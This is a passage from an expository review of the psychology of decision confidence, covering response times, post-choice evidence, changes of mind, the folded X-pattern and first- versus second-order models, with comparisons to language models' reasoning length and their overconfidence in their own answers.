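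Visibility is a separate impression of how clear the stimulus is. It indicates how hard the question is but not which answer is right. The weight w sets how much each part counts, and the exponent λ sets how strongly time lowers confidence. When λ is 0, time has no direct effect. When λ is 0.5 and the expression in square brackets equals 2, confidence is 2 after one second and 1 after four.

Hellmann and colleagues fitted the model to four existing datasets from 84 people and compared it with a version that fixed λ at 0. Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, exceeded 900 in favour of including time for two datasets but were only about 2 and 4 for the others. When the researchers left visibility out of both versions, only two of the four datasets clearly supported including time. The evidence for a direct effect of time therefore depends partly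 on what else the model includes.

One of the datasets that strongly supported a role for time in confidence had only a weak correlation between response time and confidence. In the dynaViTE model, visibility builds up during a long decision and raises confidence, which can hide the reduction from dividing by time. So a weak correlation doesn't show that people ignore how long they took.

A strong correlation between response time and confidence doesn't show that people use response time to judge how confident they are. *Evidence or Confidence* (Lee, Daunizeau and Pezzulo, 2023) describes a model in which people keep thinking until their confidence reaches a target, and the target falls as further thought becomes less worth the effort. In this model, slow decisions end with less confidence because the target has fallen, without people having to notice how long they took.

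### A slow answer with high stated confidence

A slow answer alone doesn't reveal hidden doubt. Suppose a woman takes eight seconds to answer a question and then says she is 95% sure. She may have required strong evidence before answering, in which case 95% could be accurate. She may have read the question twice, or she may say 95% about everything.

Suppose a person answers many questions under the same instructions and rates her confidence in each answer. A researcher could check whether, among the answers she rated at 95%, the slow ones are wrong more often than the fast ones. If they are, response time contains information that her ratings leave out. But that information may only be about which questions are hard. To find out whether response time predicts errors beyond the difficulty of the question, the researcher has to compare fast and slow attempts at the same question.

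On some tasks, successful attempts take longer than failed ones. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles that people solve by editing a grid. On the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. Many of the failures seem to have come from people who gave up early. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter.

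### The length of a language model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The length of this text is their closest equivalent to a response time. Researchers measure it in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time.

The time a standard model takes to produce a single token reveals little about its confidence, because every token passes through the same fixed series of layers. The model doesn't gather evidence until it reaches a boundary, so it can't spend longer on a token when the question is hard. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that response time was almost proportional to the number of tokens, with some extra slowing as the text grew. A model that replies with one letter therefore takes about as long to answer a hard question as an easy one of the same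 length. A model that reasons before answering can do more computation by writing more, but token counts are a coarse measure of effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) suggests that the depth of the layers involved in each token may be a better one.

Language models often write longer reasoning for harder problems. Wang found that five models wrote more on H-ARC puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar link for questions about the most likely explanation. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general link in tasks with invented words.

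Output length can also separate right answers from wrong ones very well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.965 for this on one benchmark. But that figure compares answers to different questions, so much of it may come from the model writing more on hard questions.

Two studies held difficulty fixed by having models answer the same question repeatedly, and found that response length still predicted error. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small models answered 150 mathematics problems ten times each. On problems with both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared the shortest and longest reasoning for each question and found that the shortest was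 up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that, for a given question, very short and very long responses were less accurate than those in between. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each response with the average length of right answers to the same question. On questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, accuracy was highest at or slightly below that average. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions. Someone with only one response to a new question doesn't know the average, so they can't tell whether 8,000 tokens is long or short for that question.

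Wang also compared right and wrong answers to the same H-ARC puzzles and found that models' failed attempts were longer, the reverse of the human pattern. But each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang was comparing different models. A model that was wordier and less able than the others could have produced the same result. In a relational reasoning task, successful attempts were longer for the models too when Wang analysed them separately from people, although each model made only five to eight errors.

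Training can change response length without a matching change in difficulty or accuracy. In *m2sv* (2026), which tested models on matching maps to street views, Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on harder examples. Small Qwen models trained for the task became more accurate but wrote about the same amount at every level of difficulty. The training in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) shortened both right and wrong answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the link between length and error was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, than in models trained to imitate examples.

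Users can also change the length of a model's reasoning. Some models have an effort setting, which works a little like asking a person to be careful. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), raising GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort on a science test increased reasoning's share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%. If the other costs stayed the same, the model did about 80% more reasoning. Higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy, so a model can reason for twice as long without being much more or less likely to be right.

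*U-Space* (2026) describes an experiment similar to the one with reversed dots. The researchers recorded the answer a model gave without any reasoning, then inserted longer and longer stretches of irrelevant counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) before the same answer to the same question. The answer was as correct as before, but some scores meant to measure the model's uncertainty moved in opposite directions as the counting grew longer. *U-Space* attributes this to the different ways the scores combine information across tokens.

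## Why does confidence change after the choice?

In a drift-diffusion model, a person answers when the running total of evidence reaches a boundary, so right and wrong answers rest on equally strong evidence. If all the questions are equally hard, decision time doesn't predict accuracy either. Confidence should then be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The simulated observers in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* had this problem, with a meta-d' of about zero when they rated their confidence at the instant of choosing. People usually have a much higher meta-d'.

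In 2010 the psychologists Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer proposed that people keep accumulating evidence after they choose. Suppose the boundaries are at +1 and −1, and the total drifts towards the right answer by 0.8 per second. After a right answer, another half-second of evidence takes the total from 1 to 1.4 on average. After an error, the total starts at −1 and the same drift takes it to −0.6, so support for the chosen answer falls to 0.6. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, we can also work out how well this support separates right answers from wrong ones:

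| Time since the choice | Average support after a right answer | Average support after an error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 s | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 s | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| 1 s | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.87 |

The person in this example gets 83% of answers right. Half a second after she chooses, her total has crossed zero, and so favours the other answer, in about 20% of the cases where she was wrong but only 2% of those where she was right. If she could still change her answer, she would correct more errors than she introduced.

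### Changes of mind

Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, observed such corrections. Three people judged whether dots were moving left or right and answered by pushing a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved. On some trials the hand set off towards one target, then curved round to the other. Most of these changes corrected an error, and they made all three people more accurate.

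The people saw nothing new while their hands were moving, but they had not yet used everything they had already seen. Signals take time to travel from the eye to the parts of the brain that weigh evidence, and a decision takes time to become a movement. Resulaj and colleagues estimated that these delays total 300 to 400 milliseconds. Because the dots moved partly at random, the researchers could check which moments had influenced each choice. Early motion favoured the initial answer, but on trials with a change of mind, the motion just before the hand moved tended to favour the other answer.

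Late evidence doesn't explain every change of mind. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found that people sometimes reversed a choice without receiving any more evidence after it, mostly when they had been slow to make it. They suggest a different mechanism causes these reversals.

People change their confidence more often than their answers. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016) gave four people a similar task with four targets, so that one movement showed both the direction they had chosen and whether their confidence was high or low. Depending on the person, they changed only their confidence on 1.4% to 5.0% of trials, and only their answer on 0.5% to 2.6%. When confidence rose during the movement, the last motion shown before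 the hand moved had supported the answer, and when confidence fell, that motion had pointed the other way.

The researchers then treated the data as if people had answered first and rated their confidence afterwards, pairing each person's initial answer with their final confidence. The final confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the initial confidence had. In an ordinary experiment, this improvement might have looked like the result of a separate process for judging one's own choices. Here, a few hundred milliseconds of extra evidence were enough to produce it.

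A choice and its rating can therefore disagree while each correctly reflects the evidence available when the person made it. In the worked example, a person who knows how fast the evidence drifts should be 83% confident in every answer at the moment of choosing. If her total then crosses zero and favours the other answer by 0.2, she should be only 42% confident in the one she gave. She thought her answer was probably right when she chose it, but a researcher who sees only the answer and the later rating may wonder why she chose something she thinks is probably wrong.

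### Late evidence or new evidence?

After choosing, people might only finish processing what they have already seen, or they might keep looking. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues, 2024) models the first possibility, using evidence that people have seen but not yet processed when they begin to respond. Its model also lowers confidence when the decision has taken a long time. The paper includes this feature because Pleskac and Busemeyer's model had predicted a weaker link between response time and confidence than they found in their own data.

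When the stimulus disappears as people respond, the only further evidence they can use is what they have seen but not yet processed. If it stays visible, they seem to use what they see after responding as well. Moran, Teodorescu and Usher (2015), in *Post choice information integration as a causal determinant of confidence*, ran three experiments that varied what people could see between giving their answer and rating their confidence. This changed how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The change could not have come from the evidence behind the answer, because people had already answered.

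Time pressure has effects that fit this account. Van den Berg and colleagues note that ratings track accuracy better when people are less rushed to give them. Moran and colleagues report that confidence is also more informative when people are rushed to make the choice itself. This would be surprising if confidence came only from the evidence behind the choice, since a hurried choice rests on less evidence. The account explains this result only if people also spend longer on the rating after a hurried choice. A lower boundary isn't enough by itself, because in the worked example the gap in support between right and wrong answers comes entirely from the time after the choice.

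Differences between people suggest the same conclusion. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* fitted models to the choices and confidence ratings of a group of patients. For 13 of 15 patients, a model in which evidence kept accumulating after the choice fitted better than one in which it stopped at the choice. On average, confidence reflected the evidence accumulated by about 0.3 seconds after the choice, and patients with a longer delay had a higher AUROC. This is only a correlation, and the delay is a model estimate, not a direct measurement.

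Researchers who want to exclude evidence that arrives after the choice can ask for the confidence rating first. Heereman, Walter and Heekeren (2015), in *A task-independent neural representation of subjective certainty in visual perception*, showed 22 people coloured moving dots for 750 milliseconds, asked how certain they were, and only then asked for their answer. Each person saw the same strength of motion and colour throughout. People were still right on 89% of the motion trials they rated "certain" and 65% of those they rated "uncertain". Evidence arriving after the reported choice cannot explain that difference. But people may have chosen silently before rating, and because the display lasted a fixed time, they need not have stopped accumulating evidence at a boundary.

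### How long a rating takes

If people go on accumulating evidence until they are ready to rate their confidence, the time they take might indicate how confident they are. Moran and colleagues proposed a model in which the accumulated evidence moves towards a second boundary that falls over time, and the boundary's height when the evidence reaches it sets the confidence rating. Stronger evidence for the choice reaches the boundary sooner, while it is still high, so the model predicts that people will give high ratings faster than low ones. They did so in the data Moran and colleagues reported.

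Chen and Rahnev (2023), in *Confidence response times*, suspected that people are fastest at giving whichever rating they use most. They reanalysed three datasets in which a total of 719 people rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and grouped the people in each dataset by their most frequent rating. In all 12 groups, that rating was also the fastest. People who mostly answered 1 took longer to give high ratings, while those who mostly answered 4 generally took longer to give low ones. The average for each dataset therefore depended on which ratings its participants used most. High ratings were faster in one dataset and slightly slower in another, and the third showed no clear trend.

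This result directly challenges three models in which high ratings are inherently faster: Moran and colleagues' model, a 2023 model by Herregods and colleagues, and a version of Pleskac and Busemeyer's model in which people choose when to stop. The main version of Pleskac and Busemeyer's model treats the time between choice and rating as fixed and doesn't predict the result, but researchers could add an effect of frequency to it. Chen and Rahnev stress that they dispute only what some models predict about timing, not the influence of later evidence on confidence.

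They suggest that people press frequently used keys faster because they prepare those presses better. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it directly because they didn't vary how often people used each rating. Whatever the cause, the time taken to give a rating is a poor substitute for the rating itself, because someone who usually answers "guess" may take longest when she is certain.

### Favouring the answer already given

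People might also give more weight to later evidence that confirms their choice. Suppose the person in the worked example gathers half a second of further evidence and halves its weight whenever, on balance, it counts against her answer. Her average support would rise from 1.4 to about 1.46 after right answers, and from 0.6 to about 0.86 after errors. She would change her mind after about 1% of her errors instead of 20%. Her AUROC would still be 0.79, because halving the unfavourable evidence doesn't change how her answers rank by support. Her confidence would be better informed than when she chose, but also biased towards the answer she gave.

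Van den Berg and colleagues found something that resembles this bias. All four participants switched answers only when the evidence favoured the other answer by more than a slight margin. But after starting towards a low-confidence target, they also needed more support to move to the high-confidence one than to choose it at the start. A bias towards confirming evidence would have made them quicker to raise their confidence. The researchers think the effort of redirecting a moving hand best explains both findings.

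In *Are you confident enough to act?*, people rated their confidence in a choice before and after an interval. Their confidence fell by about one percentage point after hard choices and rose by about one after easy ones. Neither change was significant alone, but the difference between them was. If people generally became surer of their choices after committing to them, confidence should have risen in both cases.

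### When a language model rereads its answer

A language model that states its confidence after answering can reread the question and its answer, but it receives no new evidence from outside. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They showed six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families a multiple-choice question with an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared sometimes in the model's own turn of the conversation and sometimes in the user's.

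The models were more confident in an answer when it seemed to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage, 27 when they chose from seven verbal labels, and 16 when the researchers measured the probability that the model would call the answer true. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points. Flattery alone doesn't explain this, because it would have raised the models' confidence in the user's answers instead.

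Some of this extra confidence might be reasonable. These models got between 58% and 83% of the questions right, so a model's choice is evidence for an answer, whereas a user's answer might be a guess. But in the multiple-choice test, the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, including those it would not have chosen, so a model that trusted an answer because it appeared to be its own would often have been misled. When the researchers repeated the test without listing any options, the models were still more confident in answers presented as their own, by 8 to 20 points on average. Their calibration was also worse, so the extra confidence was not justified there either.

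The models were also asked to rate "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, and this small difference in wording might account for part of the effect. The study shows that how an answer is presented affects the model's confidence in it, but it does not show that the model recognises its own work.

The experiment is good evidence of bias because both conditions contained the same question and answer, so rereading could not have supplied more facts in one than in the other. Rereading might also add information, because the model processes the answer again and could detect a mistake it missed while writing, much as people use evidence that arrived too late for their choice. To test this, researchers would have to compare the model's confidence on rereading with its original answer probability and see which better separates right answers from wrong ones.

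The published figures allow only a comparison of calibration. On average across the six models, answer probabilities differed from the true accuracy by about 22 percentage points. The probability of calling an answer true differed from it by 29 points when the answer was presented as the model's own, and by 19 when it was presented as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. That makes the model less overconfident, but it could do so by lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would not help a user decide which answers to check.

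## Is confidence a readout of the choice or a judgment about it?

When people rate their confidence in an answer, the rating may just reflect the evidence that led them to the answer. Or they may be judging the answer after giving it, much as they would judge someone else's. A language model that rereads its answer is also judging it after the fact.

Psychologists have modeled confidence both as a readout of the choice and as a judgment about it. In first-order models, the same evidence determines the choice and the confidence. In second-order models, confidence is a separate inference about whether the choice was right, and it uses partly different information.

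### One variable for both

Suppose dots are moving right or left, equally often. We can code the two states as +1 and −1. A person receives evidence x, which equals the true state plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and she answers "right" if x is above 0. If her confidence comes from the same x, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is right:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

Here |x| is the distance of the evidence from her criterion. She is 73% confident when |x| is 0.5 and 88% confident when it is 1.

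If someone choosing between "left" and "right" bases her confidence on the same evidence as her choice, her confidence can't fall below 50%, because she would have chosen the other answer if it had seemed more likely. She can be unsure, but she can't believe that she is probably wrong. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) defines error detection in a two-choice task as having that belief. The 50% limit assumes that she picks the likelier answer. Someone facing a heavy penalty for one kind of mistake might choose the safer answer while believing it to be wrong. The limit also depends on there being only two options. With four, she might be only 40% sure of her answer and still think it likelier than any of the others.

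Yet Yeung and Summerfield note that when people make mistakes in easy tasks under time pressure, they usually know it as soon as they have responded. Evidence that arrives after the choice can explain some of these cases, and a first-order model that includes such evidence does allow confidence below 50%.

### The folded X

First-order models also predict how confidence should change with the strength of the stimulus. Suppose the strength varies from trial to trial and the person doesn't know what it is. The noise still has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average distance of the evidence from her criterion:

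| Stimulus strength | Accuracy | Average distance when right | Average distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

An observer makes an error when noise pushes the evidence across the criterion. If the stimulus is strong, it takes a lot of noise to reach the criterion, so the evidence rarely lands far past it. So as the stimulus gets stronger, she becomes more confident when she is right and less confident when she is wrong. On a graph of confidence against stimulus strength, the lines for correct and wrong choices start at the same point and spread apart like the right half of an X, so researchers call this the folded X-pattern.

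The lines should start at a confidence of 75%. If stimulus strengths are spread evenly over a wide range, her chance of being right, given the evidence, is the share of a bell curve that lies on the side of the criterion she chose. When the stimulus has zero strength, this share is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, so its average is 75%.

Some researchers have treated the folded X as a statistical signature of confidence. When a brain signal or an animal's behaviour showed it, they concluded that they had found a correlate of confidence. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, list several examples of the pattern. People showed it when they judged which ear heard faster clicks and which of two countries had more people. Rats showed it in how long they were willing to wait for a reward after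 identifying an odour.

### Why the pattern settles little

The folded X depends on the person not knowing how hard each trial is. Rausch and Zehetleitner give the example of a driver trying to tell whether a traffic light is red or green in heavy rain. The colour looks ambiguous, but the driver can also see the rain, which is separate evidence about how far to trust the colour.

If the person in the table knew the strength of each stimulus, she should multiply the distance by it, and the formula would become 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × strength × |x|)). For an error at the average distance for errors of that strength, her confidence should be about 65% at a strength of 0.5 and 82% at a strength of 2. She would be more confident in the error on the easier trial because a small distance is stronger evidence when she knows the stimulus is strong.

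Rausch and Zehetleitner simulated ideal observers with good information about difficulty and found this pattern, which they call a double increase. When they made the information about difficulty very noisy, the folded X returned. Using the information never made confidence a worse guide to accuracy, so a double increase doesn't necessarily indicate poor reasoning, although some researchers had interpreted it that way. The starting point of 75% disappeared when the simulated stimuli had only a few levels of difficulty, as they do in most experiments.

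Human data vary accordingly. Of six studies that did not fit the folded X, three found a double increase, two found that confidence in errors hardly changed with difficulty, and one found each pattern in some people. The double increases all came from tasks in which people judged one feature, such as the direction of moving dots, while the experimenter varied difficulty through another, such as how many dots moved together, so people could probably see how hard each trial was. Kiani and colleagues instead attributed the increase in their dot experiment to decision time, but Rausch and Zehetleitner point out that this cannot explain one of the other studies, where decision time on errors was unrelated to difficulty.

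Finding a folded X also doesn't show that people calculate the probability of being right. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025), 60 people showed the pattern, and their average confidence in errors fell slightly, from 2.74 on difficult trials to 2.68 on easy ones. Seven rules for deriving confidence from an artificial neural network all reproduced it. In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (2018), Adler and Ma found evidence that people use rules of thumb, and argued that the experiment with clicks and countries could not have shown whether confidence is Bayesian. In another 2018 paper, they showed that a Bayesian observer stops producing the pattern if the stimulus only makes one answer more probable instead of determining which is correct.

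The pattern also doesn't help us choose between first-order and second-order models, since Fleming and Daw's simulations produced it with both. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) looked for it in GPT-4 and found that confidence separated right from wrong answers less strongly and less consistently than in people. That result alone doesn't show how GPT-4 arrives at its confidence.

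### Two signals and an inference

In their second-order model, Fleming and Daw propose that people judge their own choices the way they would judge someone else's. For example, one person might see a stimulus and make a choice, and a second person might see the same stimulus, learn what the first chose, and estimate how likely that choice is to be right. The second person would use her own noisy evidence and whatever she can infer from the choice about what the first person saw. In the model, one signal in a person's brain drives her choice and another informs her confidence. The two signals may be correlated because they come from the same stimulus and share some noise.

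Suppose again that the true states are +1 and −1 and equally common, that each signal has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise in the two signals is uncorrelated. The person chooses +1, but her confidence signal, s, reads −1. Her confidence is:

confidence = A / (A + B)

A = f(s if the state is +1) × P(choosing +1 if the state is +1)

B = f(s if the state is −1) × P(choosing +1 if the state is −1)

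The function f is the height of the bell curve at s. If the state is +1, a reading of −1 lies two standard deviations from the centre, where the height is 0.054. If the state is −1, the reading lies at the centre, where the height is 0.399. She chooses +1 with a probability of 0.841 when the state is +1 and 0.159 when it is −1. So A is 0.054 × 0.841, or 0.045, and B is 0.399 × 0.159, or 0.063. Her confidence is 0.045/0.108, or about 0.42, so she thinks she has probably made a mistake.

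The table shows how much her own choice contributes to that figure:

| Confidence signal | Chance of +1 from the signal alone | Confidence after choosing +1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 88% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| −1 | 12% | 42% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% |

When the confidence signal is neutral, she is still 84% confident, because she knows that her choices are right 84% of the time. For the same reason, her confidence drops below 50% only if the signal is below about −0.83, which happens after 57% of her errors and 3% of her right answers.

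If the noise in the two signals is correlated, the probability of each choice also depends on the confidence signal, and the choice adds less information. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations with correlated signals, a neutral reading of the confidence signal gave a confidence of only about 0.7. If the two signals are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, they are always identical, and the model becomes a first-order one that cannot detect errors.

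The model can reproduce several dissociations described earlier. A noisy confidence signal leaves accuracy unchanged but lowers metacognitive sensitivity, as in blindsight. A noisy choice signal with a clearer confidence signal could produce the results of Scott and colleagues, whose participants answered at chance but were more confident when they were right. A good confidence signal can also raise the M-ratio above 1. Maniscalco and Lau suggested that such values come from estimation errors or an unstable criterion, but Fleming and Daw say such values appear routinely in their experiments.

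The accuracy of the calculation depends on the person's beliefs about her own signals. If she thinks her choices are right 95% of the time instead of 84%, her confidence in the worked case is 72% instead of 42%, and she misses the error. The model can thus explain overconfidence without any change in the evidence. The model is also hard to refute with confidence ratings alone, because different combinations of noise, correlation and belief can fit the same data.

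### Does the choice itself change confidence?

The model's more distinctive prediction is that the order of the questions matters. If people use their choice as evidence, confidence ratings given after the choice should be lower overall than ratings given before it, and should better separate right answers from wrong ones. In a simple first-order model, the order makes no difference, because the choice adds no information beyond the evidence.

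After running their simulations, Fleming and Daw found a test of this in an experiment that Marta Siedlecka and colleagues had since published. People judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. Their confidence tracked accuracy better when they gave it after the decision than before it. Confidence was also lower after the decision, but not significantly.

People who rate last also have more time to think. In *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020) tried to limit this difference by leaving a blank second after the stimulus in every condition. Their participants decided whether a set of moving dots was mostly red or mostly green, and a cue on each trial told them which key meant which colour. They rated their confidence aloud before the cue, between the cue and the key press, or after the key press. Those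 who rated before the cue may have decided on a colour but could not yet have prepared a movement.

Wokke and colleagues found that metacognitive efficiency, measured as meta-d' minus d', was higher when people rated their confidence after the key press than before the cue. The advantage held in a second experiment with fixed keys, where confidence after the key press was also slightly lower (2.63 against 2.70). The evidence is modest because the experiments had 15 and 19 people, the tests were one-tailed, and meta-d' on its own did not differ significantly in either experiment. Pooling the data gave clearer evidence of the advantage, with a Bayes factor of 19.

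Wokke and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Activity over motor areas and the front of the brain was more closely synchronised when people rated their confidence after the key press than when they rated it before. This difference did not appear when people named a random letter instead of rating their confidence, so the key press alone did not explain it.

Other experiments support the second-order model only in part. In *Confidence in action* (2021), confidence ratings predicted accuracy better when they were given after a response, and people's reports of errors were more often right. But responding raised confidence in both right and wrong answers, whereas the model predicts a fall. *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* (Filevich, Koß and Faivre, 2020) found that these signals raised confidence without making it a better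 guide to accuracy, which contradicts the model on both counts. Responding seems to affect confidence, but it may do so by making people feel surer rather than by giving them information about their choice.

### Disturbing the premotor cortex

A more direct test is to interfere with the brain's preparation of the response. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) had 17 people find a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of noise. Participants pressed a key with the left hand for the left patch and the right hand for the right. On each trial, the researchers applied one magnetic pulse to the left or right premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Each side mainly serves the opposite hand, so the pulse sometimes disturbed the area for the hand people used and sometimes the area for the other hand.

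Accuracy was the same in both cases, but confidence differed. For pulses before the response, the published estimates imply average ratings of 2.63 for right answers and 1.89 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.74, when the pulse hit the area for the hand people used. When it hit the area for the other hand, the averages were 2.60 and 2.08, a gap of 0.52. Fleming and colleagues emphasize a loss of confidence in right answers, but in these figures most of the difference is in the ratings for wrong ones.

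Pulses just after the response had similar effects. In another 17 people, pulses over the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, had no detectable effect on confidence. The premotor result also held in a second experiment, where people judged whether stripes were horizontal or vertical, so the pulse probably hadn't just drawn attention to one side of the screen.

A model in which one variable determines both choice and confidence cannot easily explain this. If the early pulse had changed that variable, it should have changed people's choices as well. Random noise added to the ratings wouldn't depend on which hand people used. The results from the late pulses are less decisive, because those pulses could have distorted evidence still accumulating after the choice. The results show that signals related to action affect confidence, but not that people combine these signals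 with other evidence in the way Fleming and Daw propose.

How the motor system affects confidence is also unclear. *Revealing subthreshold motor contributions to perceptual confidence* (2019) measured muscle activity too weak to press a key. People were more confident after such activity in either hand, not just the one they then used to respond. The paper suggests they may have taken the activity as a sign that they had caught an error in time. People do seem to notice when they start to make a wrong response. In *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* (2026), their confidence that they had done so was related to the size and timing of the false start. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation-Induced Motor Cortex Activity Influences Visual Awareness Judgments* (2020) found that stimulating the primary motor cortex affected ratings of visual experience rather than confidence, and only when the resulting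 activity matched the response.

### Neglecting evidence against the choice

Some evidence fits neither model well. Several researchers have argued that people choose by comparing the evidence for each answer but base their confidence mostly on the evidence for the answer they chose. In 2017, Megan Peters and colleagues reported finding the same neglect of opposing evidence in brain activity.

Suppose a person sees two clouds of dots, one moving right and one moving left, and has to say which motion is stronger. In one trial the evidence is 5 for right and 3 for left, and in another it is 10 for right and 8 for left. If the noise is the same, "right" is equally likely to be correct in both trials, because the difference is 2 each time. But someone who ignores the evidence for left will be more confident in the second trial.

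This is a problem for the idea that one variable determines both choice and confidence, because the choice depends on the difference in evidence between the two answers and confidence doesn't. But the person is also using less of the evidence, so her confidence isn't a better-informed judgment about her choice either. Fleming and Daw leave to future work whether their model can accommodate this. Neglecting the evidence for the other answer would also make errors harder to notice, because that is the evidence that the chosen answer is wrong.

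### Would she give the same answer again?

First-order and second-order models usually treat confidence as an estimate of the chance of being correct. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, Caziot and Mamassian (2021) object that people without feedback have no access to the correct answer. They propose that confidence estimates self-consistency, the chance that a person would give the same answer if she saw the same stimulus again.

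Self-consistency and accuracy differ when perception is biased. Suppose a line has to tilt 1° to the right before it looks vertical to someone, and the noise in her perception has a standard deviation of 1°. When a line tilts 0.5° to the right, she will say it tilts left 69% of the time, so she is usually wrong but fairly consistent. A line that tilts 0.5° to the left is just as far from true vertical, but she will say it tilts left 93% of the time. If confidence follows self-consistency, she should be more confident about the second line.

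Caziot and Mamassian created such biases in 16 people. In one experiment, people briefly saw a strongly tilted pattern, which made the next pattern look tilted the other way, or a strong colour, which had a similar effect on the next colour. They judged one pattern and one colour, then said which answer was more likely to be correct. Comparing two answers in this way avoids metacognitive bias.

The tilted pattern shifted people's choices by 0.80 standard deviations of their sensory noise and their confidence by 0.89. For colour, the shifts were 2.14 and 1.78. The choice and confidence shifts did not differ significantly in either case. In a second experiment, people saw mostly left-tilted or mostly right-tilted patterns, and their choices and confidence again shifted by similar amounts, 0.62 and 0.57. In both experiments, confidence depended strongly on how far a stimulus was from the point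 where the person switched answers. The stimulus's distance from true vertical or neutral grey had no significant further effect.

The results show convincingly that people don't correct their confidence for biases they are unaware of. They are weaker evidence that people estimate self-consistency. Someone who was unaware of her bias and tried to estimate her chance of being correct would give the same answers, and the instructions did ask which answer was more likely to be correct. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test people who know about their bias but still misperceive the stimulus. Caziot and Mamassian suggest that someone looking at a familiar illusion stays confident in what she sees even after measuring it with a ruler, but they didn't test this.

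Confidence may follow choices less closely under some kinds of bias. In Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues' line-judging experiments, uneven frequencies shifted choices more than confidence, perhaps because they didn't change how the lines looked. Caziot and Mamassian think theirs did change what people saw.

Self-consistency also affects how researchers score confidence. If they mark a biased person's answers against the truth, her high confidence in consistent errors looks like poor insight. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* (2025) instead defines a type-2 hit as high confidence in the answer the person would usually give to that stimulus. This is close to what agreement across samples measures in a language model. This scoring method is a fairer test of whether her confidence tracks her usual answers, but it is less useful to anyone who needs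 to know whether she is right.

### When the choice and the rating conflict

Suppose a person answers "right" and then says she is only 42% sure. In the simplest first-order model, the evidence cannot have produced both responses, so a researcher has to look for another cause. If her finger slipped or she was avoiding a penalty, the rating is the better guide to what she believes. If she just dislikes giving high numbers, the choice is the better guide. If she kept weighing evidence after choosing, the rating should count for more, unless she has forgotten what she saw earlier.

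In the second-order model, a person's choice and confidence can genuinely conflict, and which deserves more trust depends on how noisy the signal behind each one is. In the worked case, the two signals are equally noisy and she should lean slightly towards changing her answer. If the confidence signal were twice as noisy, the same reading of −1 would leave her 76% confident in her choice. Her rating already takes her choice into account, so a researcher who accepts the model shouldn't average the two as if they were independent opinions. But if she is wrong about how reliable her signals are, her rating may weight them badly. With enough trials, the researcher can check this by counting how often the answers she rates below 50% are wrong.

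If people neglect evidence against their choice, low ratings deserve more attention than high ones, because a high rating may mean only that the chosen answer had plenty of evidence for it. If the same bias affects both choice and confidence, they will agree even when both are wrong. Someone who sees a right-tilted line as tilted left may be confident every time, and neither her answers nor her ratings will reveal the mistake.

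## Can the brain register an error the person does not report?

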